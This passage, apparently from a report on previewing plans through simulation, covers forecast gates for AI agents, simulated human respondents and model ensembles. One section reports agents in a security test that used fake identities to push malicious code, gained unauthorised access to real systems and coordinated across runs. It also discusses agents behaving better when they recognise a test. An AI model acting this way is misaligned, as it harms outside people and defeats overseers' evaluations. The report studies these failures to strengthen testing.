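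Some sandboxes, including the early system ToolEmu, use a language model to simulate every tool, so developers can test an agent with tools that are dangerous to run or don't exist yet. But in *MirrorGuard*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out that environments run purely by a language model don't track their own state reliably, and may, for instance, treat a deleted file as if it still existed. They therefore stored their simulated computer's files and windows in an ordinary data structure, and used the simulation to train a program that corrects an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. On real screens, the program cut the rate of unsafe behaviour in UI-TARS, an agent from ByteDance, from 66.5% to 13.0%. The text simulation was thus realistic enough to train a safeguard, though this requires less accuracy than predicting what a particular command will do.

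### Forecasts as advice and as a gate

Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts as a safeguard in two environments. HarnessAudit is a set of digital office tasks with rules about which tools and records an agent may use and where information may go. IS-Bench is a set of household chores in a simulated home. The agents worked under three arrangements:

- With no prediction, the agent simply acted.
- With advisory prediction, the agent could ask a language model to forecast the consequences of an action, and could ignore the answer.
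- With enforced prediction, a gate sent each eligible action to the forecaster and blocked it if the forecast risk was too high. The agent then had to propose something else.

In the main comparison, the forecaster was the same model as the agent. In a further test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the forecast by running the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, checking the outcome against the rules, and giving the result to the gate. The table shows safety adherence first and task completion second for the office tasks. Both are graded scores out of 100, not percentages of runs.

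| Agent | No prediction | Advisory | Enforced | Enforced, with sandbox run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 | Not reported |

The gate raised the safety score of all four models, a better result than the paper's sceptical title suggests. However, agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per office task as they did without predictions, and two of the models completed noticeably less of their work. Running actions in a sandbox instead of predicting their results made little difference to the safety scores of Qwen and GLM, but it raised Gemini's by ten points without reducing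 the amount of work Gemini completed.

On the household chores, the gate helped only Gemini, whose share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33%. The other three models' shares fell by 0.6 to 7 points. Many of these differences are too small to interpret. GPT-5.6 Terra never consulted the advisory forecaster when it was available for the chores, yet its share of safe successes fell from 27.5% to 22%. Either mentioning the tool changed the model's behaviour or differences of five points arise by chance. Repeated runs of Qwen on the office tasks without any prediction scored from 76.8 to 78.8. Qwen's eight-point gain from the gate looks real compared with that two-point spread, but it shrank to three or four points when a different model made the forecasts.

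The forecaster's advice did little to make agents safer, even when they asked for it. On the office tasks, agents consulted the forecaster in 25% to 47% of runs and nearly always changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was only 0% to 20%. In some transcripts, agents used a forecast as reassurance. In one, the agent consulted the forecaster just before submitting a formal compliance report that could not be withdrawn. The forecast was zero risk and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark's evaluator found that the agent had broken a rule about access to a neighbouring case.

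The forecasts were also worse than their accuracy suggests. Most steps in a run are harmless, so a forecaster that labels every step safe will usually be right. If five steps in a hundred are dangerous, it will be 95% accurate and miss all five. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured recall, the share of dangerous steps that the forecaster flags. For several models, recall dropped sharply when they had to predict beyond the next action, while accuracy changed little.

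### Why checking every step leaves violations in the whole run

Qwen's safety score was only 84.7 with sandbox checks, even though a sandbox run shows what a single action really does. Zhao and colleagues don't break down the remaining violations by cause, but several causes are possible under their design.

The sandbox tests one action at a time, from the current state, using the checks available. Suppose the online shop lets its agent refund up to €100 without approval, and the agent refunds one customer €90 five times. Each refund passes, and the customer receives €450. The check would catch this only if it included earlier refunds in the total. An action can also be harmless until something else happens, as when the agent schedules a job that runs overnight.

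Long runs also give an imperfect check many chances to fail. If a check misses a violation with probability $m$, and the agent proposes $k$ violations in the course of a run, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-m)^k$$

as long as the misses are independent. A check that catches 90% of violations will let at least one of ten through about 65% of the time.

Each retry gives an unsafe action another chance to pass the check, as it does for the grid agents that keep trying until a solver reports no violations. In one of the household runs, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate, which relied on forecasts in this run, blocked the action and recommended switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no switch, so it proposed pouring again. The danger hadn't changed, and the new forecast mentioned the same live strip,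 but it put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

### Why damaged forecasts still seemed to work

Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the forecasts to test whether agents used their content. With Qwen on the office tasks, they replaced the forecaster's explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

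Four of the five kinds of damage affected only the explanation and related details, not the gate's original decision on whether to block the action, so it still caught the dangerous actions it had caught before. The unfinished work is probably because an agent that learns its action is blocked, but not why, has more trouble finding an acceptable alternative.

The fifth kind of damage reversed the judgement, so the gate blocked actions the forecaster rated safe and allowed those it rated dangerous. Qwen's safety score rose again, to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. Since most proposed actions are harmless, a reversed gate blocks nearly everything, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. Any claim that a safeguard made an agent safer should therefore include the completion score.

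Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't faithfully use the content of forecasts. The experiment supports this for the explanations given to Qwen and GLM, but not for those given to Gemini, whose safety and completion both fell when the explanations were missing, irrelevant or garbled. The experiment also doesn't show that the forecaster's judgement was useless, since only the reversed condition changed that judgement.

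### When a preview helps the agent plan

SimAct, which runs candidate plans to the end of the day in a forecast copy of a simulated city, had a clearer benefit. *DynaDrive-Bench* scores each day from 0 to 100 by comparing the user's time, lateness and spending with those of a reference planner that knows the whole day in advance. An unfinished day scores zero. Across eight agents and 144 days, SimAct raised the average score from 34.6 to 48.2, and every agent improved. The score measures the user's convenience, not safety. The result closest to safety is that the number of days that failed only because the car came home without enough fuel or charge for the next day's commute was 94 without SimAct and 17 with it.

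One reason for the difference is that a program computed the outcomes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 37.5 with SimAct, 29.6 with no preview, and 24.1 when it had to predict the results of its own plans. An agent that forecasts its own actions may repeat the misjudgement that produced them. SimAct also tests whole plans, while the gate in the other experiment tested single steps. Agents have to use SimAct at the start of the day and again whenever events depart from the plan.

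The conditions favoured SimAct, because the forecast copy and the "real" city ran on the same program. The copy lacked only events that nobody could have known about, such as a crash out of sight. Even so, a fixed plan that was the best according to the forecast completed all 144 days in the forecast but failed on 31 of them when the city ran with those events. The developers had chosen difficult days, so the failure rate would be lower in an ordinary week. A copy of a real city would also have errors in its equations, which this experiment could not include.

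Agents did worse when they were forced to follow SimAct's recommendation. GPT-6 Sol scored 50.7 without previews and 59.7 when it could overrule the recommendation, but 40.6 when it couldn't, because its own choice of departure time was better than the forecast's. In the office tasks, however, an enforced gate worked better than advice. A gate only requires a forecast good enough to recognise harmful actions, whereas a recommendation that the agent must follow has to be better than the agent's own plan in every respect that counts.

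The same experiments show a risk in telling an agent the approver's exact limit. If the agent plans right up to that limit, even a small forecasting error causes a breach. The instructions stated that an energy shortfall of up to a tenth of the minimum reserve would still be acceptable. Claude models planned to finish just within that tolerance and repeatedly ended up just outside it. When the developers removed the sentence but kept the scoring the same, Claude Sonnet 5.5's energy failures on a set of 60 days fell from about six to two.

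Other agents have gained nothing from an almost perfect preview. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on tasks such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole and pushing boxes into place. The agents could first try any move in an exact clone of the environment. Most did slightly worse on average with the clone available, and only the GPT-5 models did better. Inaccuracies in the simulator can't explain these results, because the clone was exact. Many agents hardly used it, and within the GPT family the larger models used it less than the smaller ones. Agents that ran simulations often chose the wrong one, misread the result or failed to act on it.

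These models date from 2025 or earlier, and all eight newer agents that used SimAct benefited. But SimAct also required its agents to run simulations and identified the best plan for them, whereas Qian and colleagues mostly let the agent decide whether to simulate and which plan was best. When SimAct didn't identify the best plan, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored only 32.2, because it passed over cheaper plans that it had just simulated. Developers who add a simulator to an agent should therefore measure how often the agent uses it and whether its choices then improve.

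### What a valid preview of an agent requires

Previewing an agent's actions can itself do damage if their effects reach outside the test environment. The preview can also mislead if the agent behaves differently there than it would outside.

In July 2026 the first condition failed at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents trying to solve a security challenge on a simulated network also acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved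 its Claude Mythos 5 model, which made 43 runs in total.

No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download the tools they needed, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. It had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, but agents misbehaved in correctly configured runs too.

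The open connection also let one run affect another. An agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Estimates based on repeated previews usually assume that the runs are independent, which was no longer true here.

Telling an agent that it is in a simulation doesn't contain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of these cases. In a later account of its own incident, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether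 or not the model behaves as expected. The same standard makes sense for previews, since they are used to try out actions that might be harmful.

### When an agent recognises a test

The second condition fails if an agent can tell a preview from live use and acts differently. Suppose it would do something harmful in a fraction $h$ of live runs, but it recognises a fraction $d$ of its previews as tests and always behaves well in those. The previews will then show a harm rate of

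$$h(1-d)$$

With $h$ at 10% and $d$ at 90%, one preview in a hundred ends in harm, and the approver underestimates the danger tenfold.

Recognition could also cause the opposite error, if an agent takes risks with people it believes are simulated. The model gave this explanation in its reasoning during the AISI incident, and it would be reassuring if true. AISI's researchers tested it by replaying the situation in simulated copies of the original evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

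An unavoidable weakness of the replays is that they were also simulations, and the model may have noticed. They are still evidence against excusing a harmful preview just because the agent wrote that it was only a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, and recommend treating such actions as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

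Good behaviour in a preview is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the evaluation. Preview results would look the same in either case. Improvements from training should carry over to live use, but an agent that behaves well because it knows it is being evaluated may behave worse there.

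It can be hard to contain an agent and keep the test realistic at the same time. Cutting off the network contains the agent but also gives it a sign that it is being tested. AISI is now building finer network controls meant to keep the tests realistic, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

For some tasks, an approver doesn't have to rely on the agent behaving the same way twice. Caper does this for single commands by making the reviewed run the real one. For a longer task, the shop could let its agent work on a copy of the database, save the exact commands it issued, and review those. A simple program could then repeat them on the live database and stop at the first result that differs from the preview. The agent couldn't choose different commands the second time, but it also couldn't adapt if a customer placed an order in the meantime.

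## How well can simulations predict what people and institutions will do in response to a plan?

If an online shop plans to raise its delivery charge, it can use a test copy of its site to check that the new price appears on every page. The copy can't show how many people will shop elsewhere, because it doesn't include the customers. To estimate that, someone has to model them, either by writing rules for many simulated individuals or, more recently, by asking a language model how a person of a given description would respond.

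### Simulated individuals who follow rules

An agent-based model simulates many individuals that interact in a shared environment. These "agents" do not have to use AI. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* explains that each one follows rules that represent the mechanisms behind people's behaviour. At each step, the program works out what each agent can observe about the others, applies the rules and records the new state.

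Suppose a council simulates an evacuation order for a village of 100 households, using a rule that the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, in which people join in once enough others have done so. One household leaves as soon as the order arrives, another leaves after seeing one departure, another after two, and so on up to 99. Each departure triggers the next until the village is empty. But if the household that was waiting for one departure waits for two instead, only the first household leaves and the other 99 stay.

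The average number of departures that households wait for has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, a change no survey could detect. The model is still useful to the council because it suggests a step to try. In the model, if officers persuade one more household to leave at once, everyone else follows. But it can't reliably predict how many households will leave. Nobody has measured how many departures each household waits for, and the real rule may depend on something else, such as a phone call from a relative. Uncertainty about the rule is model-form uncertainty, and rerunning the model with other numbers doesn't remove it.

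### Language models that answer as particular people

A researcher can simulate a person with a language model without writing rules for their behaviour. The researcher describes the person in the prompt and asks how they would respond to a question or message. *Generative Agents* (2023) put such characters in a simulated town, Smallville, and had 100 people compare interview answers from different versions of the characters. The aim was believable behaviour, which is a much lower standard than predicting what real residents would do.

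*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations with the people they represented. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also completed surveys and experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives a person's interview and survey answers and predicts their answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

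| Method | Same answer as the person | Relative to the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Figures like those in the last column have drawn the most attention. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites 85% from the study's original version. But a method that ignores individual differences scores 75%. The best simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency. This is still impressive, since the interviews stated the answer outright for only about one question in ten. In economic games with real money at stake, however, the extra information didn't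 help. The simulations' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone and 0.21 for people repeating the games.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of people from their answers to over 500 questions, then gave both the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Random answers scored 0.629, and the same model scored 0.734 without any personal information and 0.746 with only demographics. The average correlation between twins and people was only 0.20. Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure just by predicting which questions most people answer with high numbers. Peng and colleagues calculated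 theirs across people for each question, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because of their subject matter. The General Social Survey asks about attitudes that an interview or another survey is likely to touch on, whereas many of the 19 studies put people in unfamiliar situations, which is closer to what a new plan does. Newer models may also have helped Park and colleagues, although Peng and colleagues found little improvement when they tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

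Training a model on human decisions hasn't yet solved the problem. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Its developers tested it on participants and experiments left out of training, and scored it by the probability it gave to the choices people made. These tests are good evidence about laboratory tasks with repeated choices. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when built on Centaur than on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur's underlying model is weaker or the questions had an unfamiliar format.

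Simulated people also tend to be too alike. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of simulated answers was 70% of the human spread when the simulations used only demographics, and 87% when they used interviews and surveys. This matters for previews because harm often comes from a minority who react strongly. Suppose a plan goes wrong when people's reactions are more than two standard deviations above the human average. If reactions are normally distributed, about 2.3% of real people react that strongly, compared with 1.1% of simulated people at 87% of the real spread and only 0.2% at 70%.

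Errors about individuals can average out in figures for a whole population. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that on new survey questions, about 5% of simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. For Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, the figure was about 3%. These results are for answers people already give, so they don't show how well a simulation can predict how a plan would change those answers.

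### Ranking messages is easier than sizing their effects

To estimate the effect of a message, researchers simulate the same population with and without the message and subtract one average response from the other. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this with GPT-4 for 70 survey experiments on about 105,000 Americans in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation stayed high for studies unpublished at GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory of published results can't fully explain it. The correlation was lower for megastudies, which test many interventions at once.

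As with robot simulators, predictions can correlate strongly with real results and still get the size of the effects wrong. The economist Steve Bickley, commenting on the version published in Nature in 2026, notes that GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their true size. Combining its forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone.

Counting how often a forecast matches the human result can also mislead. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed 156 comparisons from the same archive. They counted a match when the data showed that the forecast was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 times, but in 42 of those cases a forecast of no effect would also have matched, because the human effect was small. In the other 16, only GPT-4's forecast matched, and fewer than two such cases were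 expected by chance. GPT-4 therefore had some predictive ability, though much less than 58 matches suggest.

Shrinking the forecasts makes them much more accurate. The squared error of GPT-4's uncorrected forecasts was 10% lower than that of a forecast of no effect. After Shao and colleagues rescaled each study's forecasts using the results of the other studies, the error was 66% lower than that of a forecast of no effect. But the correction for one model and type of study may be wrong for another. In five experiments, Park and colleagues' best simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9. Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated an effect in a test by Shao and colleagues. Information about how many Americans want to fight global warming shifted people's beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted the simulated people's beliefs by only 0.065.

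Forecasts are also less reliable when an effect depends on circumstances or on who receives the message. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) used GPT-4 to repeat 154 published experiments and reproduced 76% of the main effects but 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A plan that helps most people but harms a few produces such an interaction.

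Predicting the results of a published experiment is easier than predicting how people will respond to a new plan, because the model may have read those results. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins showed a strong "default effect", a preference for whatever option is already selected, in a famous experiment but not in a new one.

### From what people say to what they do

Realistic answers from simulated people are poor evidence that a simulation correctly predicts an intervention's effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 climate messages in 62 countries. The correlation between errors in predicting people's answers and errors in predicting the messages' effects was only 0.10.

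Including examples from similar respondents in the prompt improved the models' predictions of individuals' answers but usually worsened their estimates of the effects. For Claude 3 Haiku, the average error in the estimated effect on environmental action rose from 8 to 44 percentage points. A researcher without experimental results for comparison would have chosen that prompt because the simulated people looked more realistic.

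Action was the hardest outcome to predict. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 among the human participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt, among the people simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The simulated people apparently acted on their opinions more consistently than the real ones. Li and Ji used small, older models, so the sizes of these errors may be out of date. They recommend comparing simulated effects with experimental ones, a check that applies to any model.

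Such errors could affect a policy of paying people to get vaccinated. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulations with official vaccination records from trials in Sweden and Ghana. In Sweden, offering people 200 kronor raised the share who got a first COVID-19 dose by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing.

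| Source of the forecast | Forecast effect of the payment, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 4.2 |
| Four other models, trained on related studies | 45, 20, 8 and −5 |
| The same four models, trained on a pilot sample | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| The pilot's own result, without a language model | 2.6 |

A government relying on one of the four models could have expected the payment to transform its campaign, while a government relying on another would have cancelled it. GPT-4o's forecast was close to the trial's result, but the model was trained after the trial was published, so it may have drawn on that result. Models trained on the pilot produced vaccination rates that looked realistic, mainly because they copied the pilot, including its random errors. Across the five measures tested in Sweden, their forecasts of the effects were no better than a forecast of no effect.

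The best recent results come from asking a model to predict the outcome directly instead of simulating a population. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Those experiments had already been published, so the model may have seen their results in training. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoided this problem by giving models the plans of studies whose results appeared only after the models' training data ended.

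OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra predicted effects for 862 questions from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its squared error was 47% lower than if it had always predicted no effect, and 39% lower than if it had predicted the average effect in the other papers. For a behaviour that half of people show, the median error is about 2.7 percentage points, and the average error of 0.098 standard deviations is almost 5 points. These predictions are accurate enough to tell a large effect from none, but often not accurate enough to tell whether a 4-point effect is real.

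The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges did so about that often. They were widest for the effects that proved hardest to predict, so an approver could use them to decide which measures need a trial. However, Vivalt's sample consists mostly of randomised experiments, which researchers can run only on measures that some people receive and others don't. The models may not be as accurate for a measure that applies to a whole country at once.

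### When the plan changes the behaviour

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models fitted to past behaviour can fail when a government uses them to choose a new policy, because people adjust to the policy. This is the Lucas critique. Suppose unemployment, $u$, depends on how far inflation, $\pi$, differs from what people expect, $\pi^e$, with all three in per cent:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

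If people have expected 2% inflation for decades, the inflation and unemployment records will fit $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$ perfectly. A government that uses this equation to simulate 6% inflation will forecast 3% unemployment. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 6%.

Economists responded by modelling people's goals and expectations, in the hope that these stay the same when the rules change. It is also useful to test whether language-model simulations stay accurate when the rules change, because their training data record behaviour under old rules. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of interacting model agents cooperated much as human groups do, although the individual agents did not behave like individual people. Such a simulation may predict a group's overall behaviour correctly under familiar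 rules but not under new ones, because its agents make decisions differently from people. To find out, researchers would have to compare it with people before and after a change of rules.

People can also react to the forecast itself. Suppose the council announces what share of drivers it expects on the coast road during an evacuation, and some drivers avoid the road if they hear it will be busy. If the announced share is $f$, let the actual share be

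$$g(f) = 0.9 - 0.6f$$

If the council announces that 80% of drivers will take the coast road, only 42% do. If it announces 42%, 65% do. The only forecast that comes true is 56%, where the announced share $f$ equals $g(f)$, the share who take the road after hearing it. The council can find this figure only if it knows how drivers react to such announcements, and it may never have made one before. Keeping the forecast secret avoids this problem, but drivers will still adjust to the order and to the traffic they see. Sometimes the reaction makes the forecast come true, as when a warning of a fuel shortage leads enough people to fill up that petrol runs out.

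### Regulators, firms and courts

Almost all of this evidence concerns individuals. Researchers can recruit thousands of people and randomly assign them to different messages, but they can't do this with institutions such as central banks. If a regulator has made only ten comparable decisions and a model correctly predicts eight, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Different leaders may also have made those decisions under different laws, and the model's training data may include accounts of all ten.

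Institutions also bargain and delay. When auditors checked on Brazil's wind and solar companies after the 2023 blackout, the companies had still not completed most of the actions the grid operator wanted. A simulation that assumed prompt compliance would have been far too optimistic. A language model could have written convincing replies from the companies, but those replies wouldn't have shown which actions the companies would carry out.

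Where an institution makes many similar decisions, as a benefits office or a busy court does, planners could record a simulation's forecasts beforehand and later check them against the actual decisions. For a rare decision, it is usually better to ask the institution what it would do. A regulator can say which part of a plan it would reject, although its answer may not be binding. A rival firm, however, has reasons to hide its intentions.

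### Where a simulated public is useful

Using simulated people to find possible objections is sensible because mistakes do little harm. The shop could ask 500 simulated customers about its new delivery charge and learn that people who place small weekly orders would pay the most, which a manager can check against the sales records in minutes. A lack of objections is much weaker evidence, because simulated people vary too little and real customers may have objections that none of them raised.

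The evidence is better for using simulations to rank messages. If the shop had twenty ways of announcing the charge, it could use a simulation to pick five to test with real customers. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "simulate-then-validate" and consider it suitable for exploratory research. The evidence does not support using a simulation alone to predict how many customers the shop would lose or how a particular customer would react, or to decide whether an evacuation order is safe.

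Researchers can also supplement a small human sample with simulated answers and use the real responses to correct errors in the simulated ones, as in the method for robot trials. The savings in participants have been modest. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, found that twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which people differ from the average, which is the information this method needs. In Batistoni and colleagues' Swedish trial, using the best model's predictions was equivalent to adding up to 15% more participants, but a simple regression on four questions about vaccines did almost as well. In Ghana, the predictions brought no detectable gain. Spreading the same number of participants over all the villages, instead of concentrating them in 45, would have cut the uncertainty by 31% to 41%.

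## How much safety does testing a plan in many different models add?

When nobody can try a plan on a small scale first, a planner can still run it in several models and see whether the results agree. Weather services, climate scientists and epidemiologists all use such collections of forecasts, called ensembles. How much safety an ensemble adds depends largely on how its members differ.

### Three ways to vary a model

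Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting states. Weather is chaotic, as *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) explains, so small differences at the start can lead to widely different forecasts. The spread of the results shows how much a forecast depends on details the instruments could not measure. A grid operator could likewise run a simulation from several sets of line flows that all fit the meter readings.

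Climate scientists also vary the uncertain numbers in a model's equations to explore parameter uncertainty. The project climateprediction.net has run tens of thousands of such variants. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues point out in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* that these variants cover a wide range of outcomes but all keep the structure of a single model.

To explore model-form uncertainty, researchers need models with different equations, which usually come from different groups. Knutti and colleagues studied a collection of 23 climate models from 16 institutions. Each institution contributed if it had the interest and resources, and most sent only their best model. Nobody selected the models to cover the plausible range, so extreme possibilities may be missing.

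In the mine example, every run of the frictionless simulator forecast around 11 units of work. A second team that included friction in its simulator might have forecast close to the true 6.5, and the approver would have seen the disagreement before the mine flooded.

### Four ways to choose between two plans

Suppose a storm is coming, and a dam operator must either release water now or hold it back. Four models give different forecasts of how much rain will fall and where, and each predicts how many homes will flood under each plan.

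| Model's forecast | Release now | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate rain above the dam | 10 | 30 |
| Heavy rain above the dam | 20 | 40 |
| Extreme rain above the dam | 80 | 100 |
| Heavy rain below the dam | 70 | 30 |

The operator could compare the plans' averages or their worst cases. A compromise is to average only the worst few per cent of results, which in finance is known as expected shortfall. With just four models, the worst half will have to do. The last option is minimax regret. A plan's regret in a model is how much worse it does there than the best available plan, and the rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest:

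$$\min_p \max_i \left[L_i(p) - \min_{p'} L_i(p')\right]$$

Here $L_i(p)$ is the number of homes that flood under plan $p$ in model $i$.

| Rule | Release now | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 45 | 50 | Release |
| Worst case | 80 | 100 | Release |
| Average of the worst half | 75 | 70 | Hold |
| Largest regret | 40 | 20 | Hold |

Each rule has a weakness. The average depends on how probable each model is, and the models are weighted equally here only because no better estimate is available. The worst case depends entirely on the most pessimistic model, so adding one far-fetched model can change which plan is chosen. Regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose someone adds a plan that floods 55 homes in the extreme-rain model and 100 in each of the others. Nobody would choose this plan, but adding it raises the largest regret of holding from 20 to 45. The largest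 regret of releasing stays at 40, so releasing is now the choice under this rule.

These rules also only compare plans. If the operator's limit is 60 homes, both plans break it in at least one model. Robust decision making, a method from the RAND Corporation, instead runs each plan under many combinations of assumptions and describes the conditions in which it fails. The US Bureau of Reclamation used it in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. For the dam, it would show that holding fails only if extreme rain falls above the dam, while releasing also fails if heavy rain falls below it. The operator could then look for a third plan, such as releasing half the water and evacuating the lowest streets. The method doesn't need probabilities for the models, but without them it has no calibration record to compare with those of weather and epidemic forecasts.

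### Why twenty models may be worth only two

If the models' errors are independent, averaging cancels much of them. Errors that the models share don't cancel. Suppose each of $N$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The sum of the errors has $N$ variance terms and $N(N-1)$ covariance terms, so the variance of their average is

$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

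The second term shrinks as models are added, but the first stays. Setting the total equal to $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$ gives the number of independent models that would do as well:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about 1.9. A million models would be worth 2.

Climate models behave much like this. Knutti and colleagues compared their simulations of present-day temperature with observations and found that averaging helped noticeably up to about five models and hardly at all after ten. They estimate that about half of the typical error would remain even with infinitely many models of the same quality. In the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, so the ensemble can never be worth more than about four independent models. Using another method, Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate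 Models*, found that 24 models were worth three or four independent ones, or about eight if they first removed the error pattern common to all. The lower figure is the relevant one for a preview, because no model in the collection will reveal the error they all share.

One cause is shared code. *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models* (Stanley, 2023) describes how Kuma and colleagues sorted 167 models into 12 families by the origins of their code, and found that models in the same family tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties. *Climate model genealogy* (2013) reports that most models in a new generation were strongly tied to their predecessors. Sharing even one component, such as an ocean model, makes two models' results measurably closer, according to work reviewed in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues,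 2019). But shared code isn't the only cause, since Pennell and Reichler found similarities across all the models, including those from unrelated centres. Climate scientists read the same papers, check their models against the same observations and face the same limits on computing power.

Keeping only the best models may not improve the average. In Knutti and colleagues' data, the average of a few good models beat the average of all the models, but the researchers chose the good ones using the same temperature records they then used to score them. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a study in which choosing models by performance alone sometimes gave a worse average than choosing at random. A likely reason is that the top performers can be near-copies of one another.

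An ensemble's average often beats most of its members, but this doesn't show that their errors are independent. Rougier argues in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error* that it could simply be a mathematical result. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts around their own mean. The squared error of the average therefore can't exceed the members' average squared error, however large their shared error is.

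All these correlations come from simulations of the present climate, and Knutti and colleagues stress that nobody knows how they carry over to the future. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) accounts for the models' shared error by including one unknown discrepancy between the whole collection and the real climate. This is similar to Kennedy and O'Hagan's term for a single simulator and has the same drawback under new conditions.

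### How well ensembles have been calibrated

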